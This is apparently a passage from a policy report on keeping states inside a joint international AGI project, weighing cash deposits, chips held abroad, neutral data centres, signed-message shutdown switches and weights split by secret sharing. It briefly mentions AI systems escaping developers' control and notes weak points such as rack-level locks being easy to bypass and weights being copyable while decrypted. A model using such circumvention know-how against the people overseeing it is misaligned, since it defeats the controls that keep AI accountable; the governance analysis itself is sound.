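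In the table, only the strongest states gain by leaving, but the middle power's commercial result is so close to zero that small changes would reverse it. If members kept buying its AI products, its company would be worth $1.4 trillion and the state would gain $130 billion. If it left with a working copy of the model weights, its chance of success might be 60 per cent and catching up might cost only $20 billion. It would then gain $350 billion under the commercial assumption and $0.8 trillion under the economic one.

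A government cannot be sure which assumption is right. Even if Washington saw only a 5% chance that a decisive lead was possible, the expected strategic gain would be $3 trillion, three times the total commercial gain.

### Whether leaving defeats itself

Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, argue that a race to superintelligence is self-defeating, which would mean that even the United States would lose by leaving. They start from the racing advocates' own assumptions that the first state to build superintelligence gets a decisive military advantage, and that governments know this and want above all to survive. If so, rivals would see such a programme as a threat to their existence. They might steal its results, which would erase the lead, or attack it before it was complete. A lead over every other country would also require very rapid progress, leaving little time to learn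 how to control the system. The few people who controlled the system could also overthrow their own country's constitution.

Katzke and Futerman illustrate the choice with a game in which each of two states gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. A state that expects the other to hold back therefore loses 8 by racing, so it needs no deposit, only enough confidence that the other will hold back, which inspections could supply. Katzke and Futerman also doubt that any realistic commitment between states could change the outcome when their survival is at stake.

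If leaving also carried a one-in-five chance of an attack that ended in ruin, that risk alone would turn the American strategic gain of $60 trillion into a loss of about $100 trillion.

The argument depends heavily on trust, as another of their examples shows. Suppose American officials see a 10 per cent chance of losing control of superintelligence if the United States builds it, and a 20 per cent chance that China will build it if the United States does not. If they consider both outcomes equally bad, building it is the safer choice.

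Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, argues that even the risk of an enormous catastrophe will not deter a state once a race has started. Suppose that the first state to deploy superintelligence wins a prize worth 20, but that deployment has a 30 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe, with a loss of 100 for every state. A state that deploys first can expect 0.7 × 20 − 0.3 × 100 = −16. If it waits and its rival deploys, it can expect −30, because it bears the same risk with no chance of the prize. Deploying is better by 14. If the loss were 1,000 instead, the two results would be −286 and −300, and deploying would still be better by 14, because the state faces the same risk whoever deploys.

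But if the rival would also wait, waiting is worth 0 and deploying is worth −16. Tan contrasts his result with a model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon, in which two states choose whether to race at all and a large enough risk makes restraint stable. A project that included every serious competitor would be closer to that model, because the first member to leave would start the race. Tan's model would fit better if a powerful rival stayed outside or another member seemed about to leave.

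A deposit would help even in Tan's case, because only the state that leaves loses it. In the example, a state certain to lose a deposit of more than 14 if it deployed would do better to wait, however bad the shared catastrophe might be. Tan proposes making developers liable for unsafe deployment and sharing the prize, and the project's common equity already shares the prize to some extent.

Katzke and Futerman's argument also applies only if superintelligence brings a decisive advantage, and this limit matters more for deposits. Rivals would be unlikely to bomb data centres to stop a profitable business, so the commercial gain of $1 trillion would remain, and much of the economic gain might too. Not every leader would count all three dangers as costs. A president who expected to control the system personally might see the concentration of power as a reason to leave.

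### How much the size of the lead matters

In Aarne and Petrie's model, a cheater's chance of winning the race depends mainly on how far ahead it can get before the other side responds. If inspectors discover the violation at once, both sides start racing almost together and the cheater's chance is close to 50 per cent. A cheater that could work in secret for a year would have a much better chance. Aarne and Petrie propose AI chips with a built-in processor that reports what the chip has been doing or blocks forbidden uses.

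The table shows how the American gain of $60 trillion changes when one assumption changes and the others stay the same.

| Change | American gain from leaving |
|---|---|
| No change | +$60 trillion |
| Chance of winning is 70%, not 80% | −$41 trillion |
| Chance of winning is 50% | −$244 trillion |
| Chance of catastrophe is 25%, not 10% | −$75 trillion |
| Winning is worth twice as much as staying, not 1.5 times | +$330 trillion |
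| The loser keeps half of what it had | +$128 trillion |

Cutting the chance of winning by ten percentage points lowers the gain from leaving by about $100 trillion, which is most of the world's yearly output. Anything that shortened a leaver's head start could therefore deter leaving far more than a deposit would. But the result is just as sensitive to how much a government values domination, which no inspector can measure. Aarne and Petrie acknowledge that their model makes cheating look less tempting than it is, because it treats defeat as no better than extinction. If the loser kept half of what it had, cheating would be worthwhile once the chance of winning reached 61 per cent.

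They also overstate the risk needed to rule out cheating. They write that no lead makes cheating worthwhile if the chance of catastrophe is above 1/W, which is 67 per cent in their example, but their own formula gives a limit of 1 − 1/W, or 33 per cent. This correction strengthens their case for cooperation.

Chips that only report violations leave both sides with large amounts of unrestricted computing power, so a race could start very fast once someone cheated. Chips that block forbidden uses prevent this. But a state that found a way around the block could get far ahead while its rivals' chips were still restricted.

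Rapid detection would deter the United States less, because it would not need to leave a joint project in secret. It could announce its departure and still have half of the project's chips and many of the engineers within its borders, while the remaining members would need time to reorganise. The United States' chance of winning would depend on whether they could run the project without it. The kill switches and the divided weights might matter more here than inspectors.

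The partners would also have to agree on the odds of winning. AI capabilities are harder to count than planes or missiles, as Rendall and colleagues point out, so governments may reach different conclusions about who is ahead. If American officials privately thought they had an 80 per cent chance of winning while their partners thought it was 60 per cent, the Americans would expect to gain $60 trillion by leaving, while their partners would expect them to lose more than $140 trillion. The partners would then see no need for a deposit from the member most tempted to leave.

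## Budgets and ratification: what governments could deposit, and would

If a state that left had an 80 per cent chance of losing its deposit, the deposit would have to be $1.25 trillion on the commercial estimate of the American gain, which is $1 trillion. It would have to be $30 trillion on the economic estimate and $75 trillion on the strategic one. The IMF's *World Economic Outlook* (2026) projects world output of about $126 trillion this year, so no government could deposit the strategic amount, which is more than half of that.

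The smaller members and the middle powers would not need to make a deposit, except for any middle power that might leave with a working copy of the model weights.

### What governments own

The table compares these deposits with official reserves, meaning the foreign currency, gold and claims on the IMF that a country's treasury or central bank holds. The Netherlands represents the smaller member and Britain the middle power. The figures are rounded, with gold valued at $4,000 an ounce.

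| Country | Reserves and gold | Share of yearly output | Deposit needed, commercial estimate | Deposit needed, economic estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Netherlands | $0.1 trillion | 7% | none | none |
| Britain | $0.2 trillion | 5% | none | none |
| Britain, if it could take the weights | $0.2 trillion | 5% | $0.44 trillion | $1 trillion |
| China | $3.7 trillion | 18% | $0.25 trillion | $10 trillion |
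| United States | $1.3 trillion | 4% | $1.25 trillion | $30 trillion |

China could pay the commercial deposit from its reserves many times over. It had $3.4 trillion in foreign currency at the end of September, according to Xinhua's *China's forex reserves fall 1.11 pct in September* (2026). A month later it had 78.3 million ounces of gold, according to EconoTimes' *China’s Gold Reserves Post a 24th Consecutive Monthly Increase* (2026). Britain could not cover even the smaller deposit it would have to make if it could take the weights.

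The United States owns assets worth almost exactly the commercial deposit, but about four-fifths of their value is in gold. Gold cost more than $5,000 an ounce before the war in Iran began in late February and less than $4,000 in early November, according to *Китай увеличи покупките си на злато за осми пореден месец* (2026), in the Bulgarian newspaper 24 Chasa. The American stock of about 261 million ounces lost more than $250 billion in value in those eight months. A gold deposit that was just large enough in February would have been a fifth too small by November, even if no one had changed their behaviour. The loss might not hurt officials much, because the Treasury still values the gold on its books at $42.22 an ounce, or about $11 billion in all.

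The gold would also have to leave American soil, or the US government could refuse to release it. Germany already takes that risk by keeping more than a third of its gold, worth about $160 billion at recent prices, at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York. If the two countries joined the same project, the United States, as the strongest member, would start with a large German asset within its reach.

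Governments hold reserves to use in a crisis, and a central bank cannot use money in escrow. South Korea had a similar problem in November 1997. It reported about $24 billion of reserves, but had placed much of the money with the foreign branches of Korean banks, which could not repay it. Only about $7 billion was usable, and the country had to borrow from the IMF. A Korean government would be reluctant to lock up reserves again.

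In many countries, the government also has no right to hand over the reserves. During the euro crisis in 2011, other leaders proposed using some of Germany's reserves to strengthen the euro area's rescue fund. The Bundesbank, Germany's central bank, refused, and the government backed it.

Sovereign wealth funds, which invest public money for the long term, are an obvious alternative, but most of the largest belong to countries outside the proposed founders. Norway's fund holds about $2 trillion, roughly four times the country's yearly output, and the Gulf states and Singapore also have very large funds. Among the nine founders Forethought proposes, the funds of Australia, New Zealand and South Korea hold a few hundred billion dollars at most, and Australia and New Zealand have earmarked much of theirs for pensions. If the founders wanted large deposits, they would have reason to invite Norway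 or the United Arab Emirates, though neither would be the member most tempted to leave.

### The sum tied up and its yearly cost

A deposit of $1.25 trillion is about a quarter of the American government's yearly revenue, so the government would almost certainly borrow it. Suppose it borrowed at 4.5 per cent and the custodian earned 4 per cent, close to the short-term interest rate that the Federal Reserve set in September. The government would pay about $56 billion a year in interest and earn $50 billion, for a net cost of about $6 billion. A 1 per cent yearly risk of wrongful forfeiture would add an expected $12.5 billion, bringing the total to about $19 billion a year, or 0.06 per cent of American output.

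Budget rules can reflect this difference. When Congress approved about $108 billion for the IMF in 2009, its budget office put the cost at about $5 billion, because the government expected to get most of the money back. Eurostat, the EU's statistical office, likewise treats money that euro area governments pay into their rescue fund as the purchase of an asset, so the payments raise their debt but not their deficits.

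The cost would not stay this low for a deposit of $30 trillion, because that would roughly double the federal debt that investors hold, and lenders would demand higher interest on all of it. France did raise about a quarter of a year's output after 1871, equivalent to about $8 trillion for the United States today, but it was paying to end the German occupation of its territory.

A government that forfeits a borrowed deposit still owes the debt, so borrowing does not by itself weaken the deterrent. But it moves the loss to later taxpayers, who will repay it easily if AI makes the country much richer. It also matters who the lenders are. If Japanese and German savers bought the bonds, the United States could respond to a forfeiture by refusing to repay them. That would badly damage its credit, but a government expecting a decisive strategic advantage might not care.

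The custodian would also have to decide what to buy with the money. American government bonds would be a poor choice for an American deposit, because the United States could leave the agreement and refuse to honour them. The custodian would have to hold gold or other countries' bonds instead. To pay in that form, the United States would have to buy more than $1 trillion of foreign assets, which would probably push down the dollar and annoy the trading partners it was trying to reassure.

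### What states have paid into joint bodies

The closest precedent for a large joint payment is the European Stability Mechanism, the euro area's permanent rescue fund. Its members paid in about €80 billion between 2012 and 2014, roughly 0.8 per cent of their yearly output, and promised over €600 billion more if needed. An American deposit of $1.25 trillion would be about five times as large relative to output.

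Members of the International Monetary Fund (IMF) have subscribed much more. Their quotas, which determine their contributions and votes, totalled about $650 billion before an increase that the governors approved in 2023. But members normally pay only a quarter of a quota in reserves and the rest in their own currency, often as notes that the Fund can cash when it needs the money. Most of the American quota is therefore a claim on the United States.

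Payments to the ESM and the IMF do not work as bonds against leaving. The ESM treaty has no procedure for withdrawal. A government that breaks the treaty's rules keeps its capital, although one that fails to pay a required contribution loses its votes until it pays. IMF members may leave at any time by writing to the Fund, which then settles accounts and returns what it owes them. The Fund does the same for members it expels for breaking their obligations.

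The designers had good reason to avoid forfeiture. The ESM's capital backs the money it raises from investors, who would trust it less if that capital depended on disputes among its members. The IMF wanted as many countries as possible to join, and a country that expects its money back risks little by joining. An AI project would face the same choice between forfeiture and wide membership.

Britain's departure from the European Investment Bank, the EU's lending arm, comes closer to forfeiture. When Britain left the EU in 2020, the two sides agreed that the bank would return its €3.5 billion of paid-in capital in yearly instalments over more than a decade. Britain received no interest and no share of the bank's retained profits, which were worth considerably more than the capital. The loss did not stop Britain from leaving, and few voters in the 2016 referendum can have known about it.

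### Parliaments and courts

Governments sign treaties, but legislatures usually control the money. In Germany, about 37,000 people joined a single complaint against the ESM treaty, arguing that it would take control of the budget away from the Bundestag, the elected lower house. In September 2012, the Federal Constitutional Court let Germany ratify the treaty on condition that the country's liability could not exceed €190 billion without Germany's consent and that the fund's secrecy rules would not keep parliament uninformed. The court upheld the treaty in its final judgment in 2014.

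The ceiling equalled about 60 per cent of that year's federal budget, yet the judges left it to the Bundestag to decide whether Germany could afford it. They were stricter about open-ended commitments. In an earlier judgment on aid to Greece, the court had held that the Bundestag may not accept permanent liability for other states' decisions when the consequences are hard to predict.

A fixed deposit that Germany could lose only by its own choice would probably satisfy these principles. Patell and Guest suggest a clause that raises the deposit automatically as the economy grows, but this would be harder to defend. The Bundestag would probably have to approve each increase, giving Germany a regular chance to stop paying. A wrongful forfeiture would raise the court's other concern, because a foreign body would have spent German public money.

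The American delay in approving reform of the IMF shows how long a legislature can take even when the money is not really in dispute. In December 2010, the Fund's members agreed to double its quotas and shift some votes to countries such as China and India. The reform needed 85 per cent of the votes, so it could not pass without the United States, which held almost 17 per cent. The Obama administration had helped to design the reform, and the larger American quota replaced money that the country had already promised the Fund in another form. But Congress did not approve it until December 2015, as part of a large spending bill. Some Republicans thought the IMF had lent too freely to Greece, and others wanted concessions on unrelated matters.

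A deposit for an AI project would be harder to get through Congress, because it would require new money that the United States could lose. A formal treaty needs the support of two-thirds of the Senate. The president could instead seek a simple majority in both houses, as with many trade agreements, but Congress would still have to provide the money. Democrats will control both houses from January 2027, so President Trump would need Democratic votes to fund such a project.

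### A billion dollars for a lasting seat

Fortune (2026) reported that in January 2026 the Trump administration asked for at least $1 billion from each country seeking a permanent place on the new Board of Peace. President Trump set up the board to oversee the rebuilding of Gaza and perhaps to deal with other conflicts. The administration sent a draft charter to about 60 countries, according to the German broadcaster DW.

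*Full text* (Magid 2026) reproduces the charter that accompanied the invitations. Members serve for up to three years, and the chairman, Trump, decides whether to renew their terms. The limit does not apply to a state that contributes more than $1 billion in cash during the first year. Any member may leave at once by written notice, but the charter does not provide for refunds. The chairman can also remove a member unless two-thirds of the members object, so a state could pay for a permanent seat and then lose it.

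This payment is a sunk cost, so it gives a member no reason to stay. A member that leaves loses only its seat, which has value only as long as the Board does.

Several governments pledged money at the Board's first meeting in February, including $10 billion from the United States, $1.2 billion from the United Arab Emirates, and $1 billion each from Qatar and Saudi Arabia (Reuters, 2026). By April, only the Emirates, Morocco and the United States had paid anything, according to Reuters' *Trump's peace board faces cash crunch, stalling Gaza plan, sources say* (2026). In November, The Times of Israel's *Board of Peace envoy to visit Russia and Japan* reported that the Board had received less than 2 per cent of the $17 billion pledged. That is under $340 million, so no state can have paid the full $1 billion by then.

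The slow payment is partly deliberate. In September, the Board's chief financial officer said the Board had called for only $280 million and did not want money in the bank before it could use it, according to JNS's *Board of Peace opposes ‘evacuation’ from Gaza*. The war in Iran and the deadlock in Gaza also gave governments reasons to wait. The episode is therefore weak evidence of how much states would pay to belong to a successful project, but better evidence of how little a pledge secures. Partners in an AI project would want the money before they shared any knowledge.

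### Who would declare a breach

A custodian can keep a deposit only after someone decides that the depositor has broken the agreement. Under the Board of Peace charter, the chairman has final authority to interpret the charter. Few governments would deposit a large sum on those terms, and the United States would not do so if the chairman were foreign.

The members of an AI project could vote on breaches instead. In Forethought's proposal, the United States would have 52 per cent of the votes, so it could acquit itself by simple majority. If the accused member could not vote, the others could convict it whenever they wanted to expel it or take its money. Governments also vote politically, as the Council did when it cancelled the fines on Spain and Portugal.

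An international court would be more impartial, but the states that matter most have avoided such courts. Seven of Forethought's nine founders accept the general jurisdiction of the International Court of Justice, with various reservations, but South Korea and the United States do not. The United States withdrew its acceptance in the mid-1980s, after the court agreed to hear Nicaragua's complaint about American support for rebels there. China's present government has never accepted the court's general jurisdiction, and in 2016 it rejected an arbitration ruling on its claims in the South China Sea. The World Trade Organization has been unable to hear appeals since December 2019 because the United States has blocked the appointment of judges.

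Incentives explain this pattern. Suppose every government thinks there is a one-in-five chance that it will one day want to leave. If leaving would be worth $1 trillion to the United States, a binding rule that kept it in would cost it $200 billion on average. The Netherlands would lose by leaving, so the rule would cost it nothing. It would also gain more from the rule, because a small state needs protection in case a strong partner changes its mind.

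Schelling's point about the right to be sued gives the United States a reason to accept the rule anyway, since its partners may offer better terms if it can bind itself. The strength of this reason depends on how much it needs them. It needs Dutch chipmaking machines and Japanese and South Korean suppliers much more than it needs those countries' money or votes. These countries could make a binding rule a condition of joining, but they depend on the United States for their defence, and it could threaten them in turn.

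A national security exception could make such a rule meaningless. Many trade agreements let a government take any action it considers necessary for its essential security, and the United States has long argued that no court may review such a decision. Frontier AI is clearly a matter of national security, so a treaty with this kind of exception would in practice let a state decide for itself whether its actions counted as leaving.

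Iran and the United States once let a tribunal draw on a large deposit. When they settled the hostage crisis in 1981, they put $1 billion of Iran's frozen money into a security account with a subsidiary of the Dutch central bank. The tribunal, in The Hague, had three Iranian, three American and three neutral judges. It heard claims against Iran and paid successful American claimants from the account. Iran had to refill the account whenever it fell below $500 million. American claimants received more than $2 billion in total.

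The arrangement worked while the account was funded, but in late 1992 Iran stopped refilling it fully. The United States complained to the tribunal, which ruled in 2000 that Iran had to replenish the account, but by then the United States could not easily make Iran pay. Iran had also accepted the terms when its assets were already frozen, and the United States, the stronger party, deposited nothing.

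### What Washington and Beijing accept

Neither the United States nor China supported binding international limits on AI in late 2026. According to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, Trump said at the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen in November that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation or anything to control or stifle" AI, which his administration calls "super intelligence". In the same remarks, he called it "almost completely good" but said it needed watching.

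Xi Jinping has spoken more favourably of controls. He told Trump that the two countries should work together to prevent security risks and keep AI under human control, according to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), which cites Xinhua. But he did not propose an enforcement body, and China has a long record of resisting outside judgement of its conduct.

In September, the United States and China set up a dialogue to "exchange views" on AI's risks and benefits, along with a channel for reporting AI incidents, according to official statements quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). The channel was still not working in mid-November, according to VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026). The American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said Trump and Xi also agreed in Shenzhen that humans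 must always take part in military decisions involving AI, but no written statement from the meeting includes this. Since the two governments have not put that commitment in writing, they are a long way from depositing money to secure it.

The United States has gone further with friendly countries. In November, it signed a declaration on protecting AI supply chains with nine partners, including Britain, Japan, South Korea and Australia, which Forethought also lists as founders. Canada, Germany, the Netherlands and New Zealand did not sign. The signatories promised to work together against the theft and smuggling of AI technology. China's foreign ministry responded by criticising closed, exclusive groupings. Beijing would see a joint project without China as such a grouping, and might build up its own programme in response.

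Some American politicians want much more. Yassamin Ansari, a Democratic House member, has called for an urgent pause in advanced AI development and a ban on artificial superintelligence. Her party's victory in the midterm elections makes national rules more likely, but the president still negotiates treaties. Members of Congress who want to ban superintelligence may also be reluctant to fund a project to build it.

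### Whether a severe scare would change this

Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American research institute, expects mistakes in military AI to continue "until a catastrophic error forces everyone to reconsider". On this view, governments' positions in late 2026 are a poor guide to what they would accept after an AI system had killed thousands of people or escaped its developers' control.

Past public spending supports him. In March 2020, soon after the coronavirus reached the United States, Congress approved about $2 trillion in relief. That July, EU governments agreed to borrow €750 billion together, after years in which Germany and the Netherlands had resisted common debt. Three days after Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, Germany's chancellor announced a €100 billion fund for the armed forces. About three months later, the Bundestag amended the constitution to allow it. A deposit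 of $1.25 trillion would not be unusual in such a crisis.

Frightened governments have also signed treaties quickly. The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain agreed to ban most nuclear tests in August 1963, ten months after the Cuban missile crisis. Five months after the Chernobyl reactor exploded in 1986, governments adopted a convention requiring them to notify each other of nuclear accidents.

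However, these treaties left governments to decide questions of breach themselves. A party to the test ban may withdraw on three months' notice if it decides that extraordinary events have endangered its supreme interests. The Chernobyl convention provides for binding settlement of disputes but lets governments opt out, as the United States, the Soviet Union and China did.

The nearest historical parallel to a joint AI project failed on this point. In June 1946, less than a year after Hiroshima, the United States proposed an international authority to own or control all dangerous nuclear activity. Bernard Baruch, who presented the plan, insisted that no country should be able to use its Security Council veto to escape punishment for a violation. The Soviet Union refused. It was secretly building its own bomb, and the Americans meant to keep theirs until the new system was working. Each side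 wanted the other to be bound first, despite the fear Hiroshima had caused.

The effect of an AI scare would also depend on what governments learned from it. If an AI system nearly escaped control, they might come to see a race as more dangerous. In the estimates based on Aarne and Petrie's model, a moderate rise in that danger was enough to make leaving the agreement a loss for the United States, so no deposit would be needed. But if one country used AI to disable another's defences in an afternoon, governments would learn how much a lead was worth, and the gain from leaving could become several times larger. Such a scare might persuade parliaments to approve a deposit, but the deposit would then be far too small to offset the gain from leaving.

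Political alarm also fades, so the treaty would have to be ready before it does. The ESM came into force about eighteen months after the political agreement on its main features, and its members took another year and a half to pay in their capital. Supporters of a deposit could shorten this by negotiating the text, choosing the custodian and obtaining legal opinions beforehand. They could also plan to fund the deposit from reserves, which governments can transfer within days, and replace these later with borrowed money.

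## Design proposals: chips, data centres and model weights as security

A cash deposit large enough to deter the United States would strain its budget, and AI-driven growth could later make the sum too small to deter it. Some researchers have therefore looked for other assets to deposit, including ones that might keep their value to a state that AI has made much richer. Others, such as AI chips, would remain useful to their owner while another country held them.

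### Chips in another country

Patell and Guest suggest that the United States could house many AI chips in a country it has little control over. Americans would use the chips remotely to train or run models. If the United States broke its promise, the host might be able to seize or destroy the chips.

Because the owner can still use the chips, they can stay abroad indefinitely and are cheaper to post than cash. If a government deposits $250 billion in cash, gives up a yield of 1 per cent and runs a 1 per cent yearly risk of wrongful forfeiture, the deposit costs it $5 billion a year. Chips of the same value that are as productive abroad as at home would cost it half that, because only the forfeiture risk would remain.

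Chips can also deter in a way that money can't, because a state that forfeits them is less likely to succeed in building frontier AI, while one that forfeits money may be just as able to. On the commercial estimate, the United States would gain about $1 trillion by leaving a joint project if it had a 90 per cent chance of success. If losing its chips abroad cut that chance to 60 per cent, the gain would shrink to about $0.2 trillion, and the loss of chips worth $250 billion would outweigh it.

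The effect is much larger if AI brings a decisive lead. On the strategic estimate, lowering the American chance of winning by ten percentage points was enough to turn the gain from leaving the agreement into a loss. The United States could never deposit enough cash to offset that gain, but it might be able to keep enough chips abroad that losing them would lower its chance of winning by ten points.

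The deterrent depends on how quickly the state could replace the chips, and a government that planned to leave the agreement could order replacements first. It could also reduce the share of its chips held abroad by installing new ones at home. If a state keeps 40 per cent of its chips abroad, doubles its total every year and installs all the new chips at home, the share abroad falls to 20 per cent after one year and 10 per cent after two. A treaty would therefore have to fix the share of each member's computing power held abroad, and inspectors would have to count the chips at home.

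Most American AI chips belong to companies, so the government would have to buy the chips it deposited or persuade their owners to risk losing them. Private ownership might strengthen the deterrent, because the companies, like export industries, could lobby against leaving the agreement, though they would also lobby against signing it.

### Taking the deposit back by force

A state with a decisive advantage might take its chips back by force. As a partial answer, Patell and Guest propose that the custodian destroy the chips as soon as it sees the breach, as with any other deposit.

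In their case the breach is an attack on another country, which is hard to miss, but a member that left a joint AI project might attack nobody. It could announce that a national security exception allowed it to train its own models, and argue about this for weeks. The custodian would have to choose between destroying chips worth hundreds of billions of dollars during a legal dispute and waiting until it might be too late. It could reduce this problem by cutting off remote access at once and destroying the chips only if the owner tried to seize them. The owner would lose the use of the chips but could regain it if the accusation proved false.

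Choosing a host is also difficult. Japan or Germany would be reluctant to seize American chips because they depend on the United States for their defence, which lowers q in the deterrence condition, the chance that a leaver loses its deposit. A country that the United States could not pressure, such as China, might seize the chips without good cause, which raises w, the yearly chance of wrongful loss.

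Patell and Guest also consider penalties that take effect without a decision by the custodian. A mechanism inside the depositor's own territory could cut the power to important military data centres if it detected that the state had launched a first strike. They compare this with the United Nations sanctions on Iran, which were to return automatically after a complaint of serious non-performance unless the Security Council voted to keep them lifted. Britain, France and Germany used that procedure in 2025. Russia and China rejected the result, so the automatic procedure did not end the dispute over whether a penalty was due.

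A physical mechanism would leave less room for argument, but someone could trigger it with false evidence. Patell and Guest are unsure whether it should include an override, because a state with a decisive advantage might use the override to escape, but without one the mechanism could do disastrous damage by mistake. The state could also build new AI systems outside the mechanism's reach.

### Historical treasures

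Chips may be a poor answer to the problem of growth, because an economy that AI had made ten times larger could probably build replacements. Patell and Guest suggest historical artefacts, which would avoid this problem because no amount of growth would make them replaceable. The United States, for instance, might deposit the signed copy of the Declaration of Independence.

National treasures mean little to most custodians, who would therefore gain little by inventing a breach. Ordinary citizens would also notice the loss of a treasure more readily than the loss of a bank balance. But a leader who expected to dominate the world might not care, and few custodians would burn a national treasure, so a threat to keep it would be more believable.

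The United States held Hungary's royal crown from the end of the Second World War until 1978, for much of that time at Fort Knox. Hungary remained a Soviet ally throughout, but this is weak evidence about whether holding a valued object influences a state, because the crown did not secure a particular promise and Soviet troops gave Hungary little choice. The case does show that a holder can keep such an object for decades without needing to harm it.

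### Neutral data centres

Inspectors need a way to check that a state's computations comply with an agreement without learning its secrets. In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues propose a data centre under neutral control, either in a third country or under an international institution. Both sides would inspect it and share control of access, so nothing would normally go in or out unless both agreed.

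A centre that only checked compliance would hold little of value, but Harack and colleagues point out that states could also train and run their own models there. A state that did so would lose some of its computing power if it left the agreement. They suggest that states might move their compute to neutral territory gradually and in lockstep, reassuring each other as they go.

Patell and Guest ask how one state could reassure its rivals, so only that state puts chips at risk. Harack and colleagues describe a scheme in which every participant puts chips at risk, which suits a joint project better. If two states each moved 5 per cent of their chips a year, neither would risk much in the first year. But the early instalments would also deter little, so the project would have to hold back its most valuable knowledge until more chips had moved.

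States could guard a data centre on neutral ground as they usually guard their embassies, but the host could still seize it by force. The host could also limit which staff and equipment entered and monitor the signals that came out. Each side might reserve the right to wipe or even destroy the machines to protect its data in a raid.

That right need not weaken the deposit, because a state that destroyed its own chips on leaving would lose them just as if the host had destroyed them. The host would also have less reason to invent a breach in order to keep the chips, since it would know that the owner could destroy them. Williamson's king wanted the same protection when he sent the daughter whom her captor would value less.

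Harack and colleagues think that a data centre used only for verification would give its host little power, and that spreading the work over several countries would reduce that power further. A data centre full of a great power's best chips would be more tempting to seize, so having several hosts would matter more. They say that builders could plausibly start on such facilities immediately, but that the main technical barriers are security problems with no publicly known robust solution.

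States can also expose assets to attack without moving them. Harack and colleagues imagine two powers that believe AI development, rather than the use of existing models, could shift the balance between them. The two could agree to do all their development in large data centres at known locations and run finished models on small units at secret locations. A state that began to leave the agreement would put its development centres at risk of attack, but its rival could not disarm it completely because many of the hidden units would survive. The known data centres would serve as hostages on their owner's soil, within reach of the other side's missiles. Because the owner would never have handed them over, it could not escape the threat by seizing them back. Carrying out the threat would, however, mean bombing a nuclear-armed state.

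### Shutdown switches

Forethought's proposal for a joint project combines protections that make a departing member lose something, as a hostage does, with others that block it from taking something with it. The half of the project's compute outside the United States works as a hostage, because the United States would lose access to machines it had helped pay for if it left. The shares, the votes and the right to buy frontier chips also work as hostages. Shutdown switches and split weights are mainly blocks, since they stop a government from using a data centre or model it has seized.

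A hostage and a block can both satisfy the deterrence condition. A hostage increases what a state loses by leaving the agreement, while a block reduces G, its gain from leaving. A block is especially useful against a state that expects leaving to give it a decisive lead, because no deposit could match that gain.

The switches would matter more because the partners could not rely on a vote. Forethought's draft treaty requires two-thirds of the votes for major decisions, including enforcement, so the United States, with 52 per cent, could veto any enforcement against itself. A switch would let the other founders act despite a veto.

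Forethought leaves open how many founders would have to act together. The table assumes that the eight other founders decide independently, and that each has a 1 per cent chance each year of wrongly deciding to shut down the American data centres and an 80 per cent chance of deciding to do so if the United States really left.

| Founders needed to shut the data centres down | Yearly chance of a wrongful shutdown | Chance of a shutdown if the United States leaves |
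|---|---|---|
| Any one | 7.7% | almost 100% |
| Any four | below 0.001% | 99% |
| Any six | practically nil | 80% |
| All eight | practically nil | 17% |

Requiring four founders looks best here, but the founders would share intelligence and make the same mistakes, so a wrongful shutdown would be more likely than the table shows. They would also face the same American pressure. If that pressure cut each founder's chance of acting to 50 per cent, a rule requiring four would work 64 per cent of the time, and one requiring six only 14 per cent.

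If the data centres shut down only when they receive a command, a government could keep them running by cutting the line. In *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (2025), the philosopher Nick Bostrom describes the reverse arrangement. Several countries each hold a cryptographic key and regularly send signed messages to the American data centres, which run only while enough messages arrive. Cutting the line would then stop the machines. The government would have to forge signatures to keep them running, which should be much harder.

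Engineers with physical control of the building could still try to remove the lock. Harack and colleagues, who discuss similar licences for AI hardware, think locks on whole racks of chips might be easy to work around, while locks built into each chip could be extremely difficult to defeat. They add that states may find mutual licences unattractive because each would give others power over its machines, although nuclear deterrence also rests on mutual vulnerability.

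Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI*, the newsletter version of the proposal, concedes in a footnote that the United States might not accept shared switches. It offers a milder variant in which each founder owns a fixed fraction of all the chips and can destroy its own at any time if it thinks others are breaking the agreement. If Washington seized the American data centres, Japan could destroy the Japanese chips inside them. The threat is believable because Japan would already have lost the use of those chips. But the United States would keep its own chips, so this variant protects the partners' property without taking any security from the United States.

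### Split weights

Forethought suggests dividing the encrypted model weights among the founders with a method such as Shamir's Secret Sharing, which splits a secret so that a chosen number of holders can recover it together and a smaller group learns nothing. In the simplest version, a dealer hides a secret number, such as 7, as the starting height of a straight line that rises by 3 with each step. He gives three people the line's heights after one, two and three steps, which are 10, 13 and 16. The first and third people can work out that the line rises by 6 over two steps, or 3 per step, so it started at 7. One person alone can't, because lines from any starting height could pass through his point. The method can hide numbers of any size, including the key to an encrypted model, and curves of higher degree allow other rules, such as requiring six of nine holders.

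Under that rule, the United States would need five other founders to unlock the weights, while the other eight could unlock them without it. If the United States left, it would lose a model it had helped to build, and its former partners could keep the project running if they had enough compute.

The protection is weakest when the model is in use, because a data centre has to decrypt the weights to run it, and a government that controls the building might copy them then. A copy would defeat any later penalty, because a custodian can't repossess information. Forethought proposes the scheme only "if technically feasible" and asks for very strong security around it. Even if the weights stayed secure, a departing state with its own chips and engineers could train another model.

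### Shares that a state could lose

Bostrom would leave AGI development to one or more companies that investors around the world could own. Foreign governments, including the host country's rivals, could buy shares, perhaps up to 20 per cent per country. If such a company were worth $2.65 trillion, a 20 per cent stake would be worth $530 billion. Unlike cash, the stake would rise in value as the company succeeded.

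Bostrom suggests overseas holding companies and data centres in several countries to make the shares hard to confiscate, so that foreign investors will trust the host. He does not propose the shares as a deposit, but a treaty could use them as security if each government placed its shares with a custodian and agreed to forfeit them for one specified act, such as training frontier models outside the project. Investors might worry that the host would stretch this exception to cover ordinary disputes.

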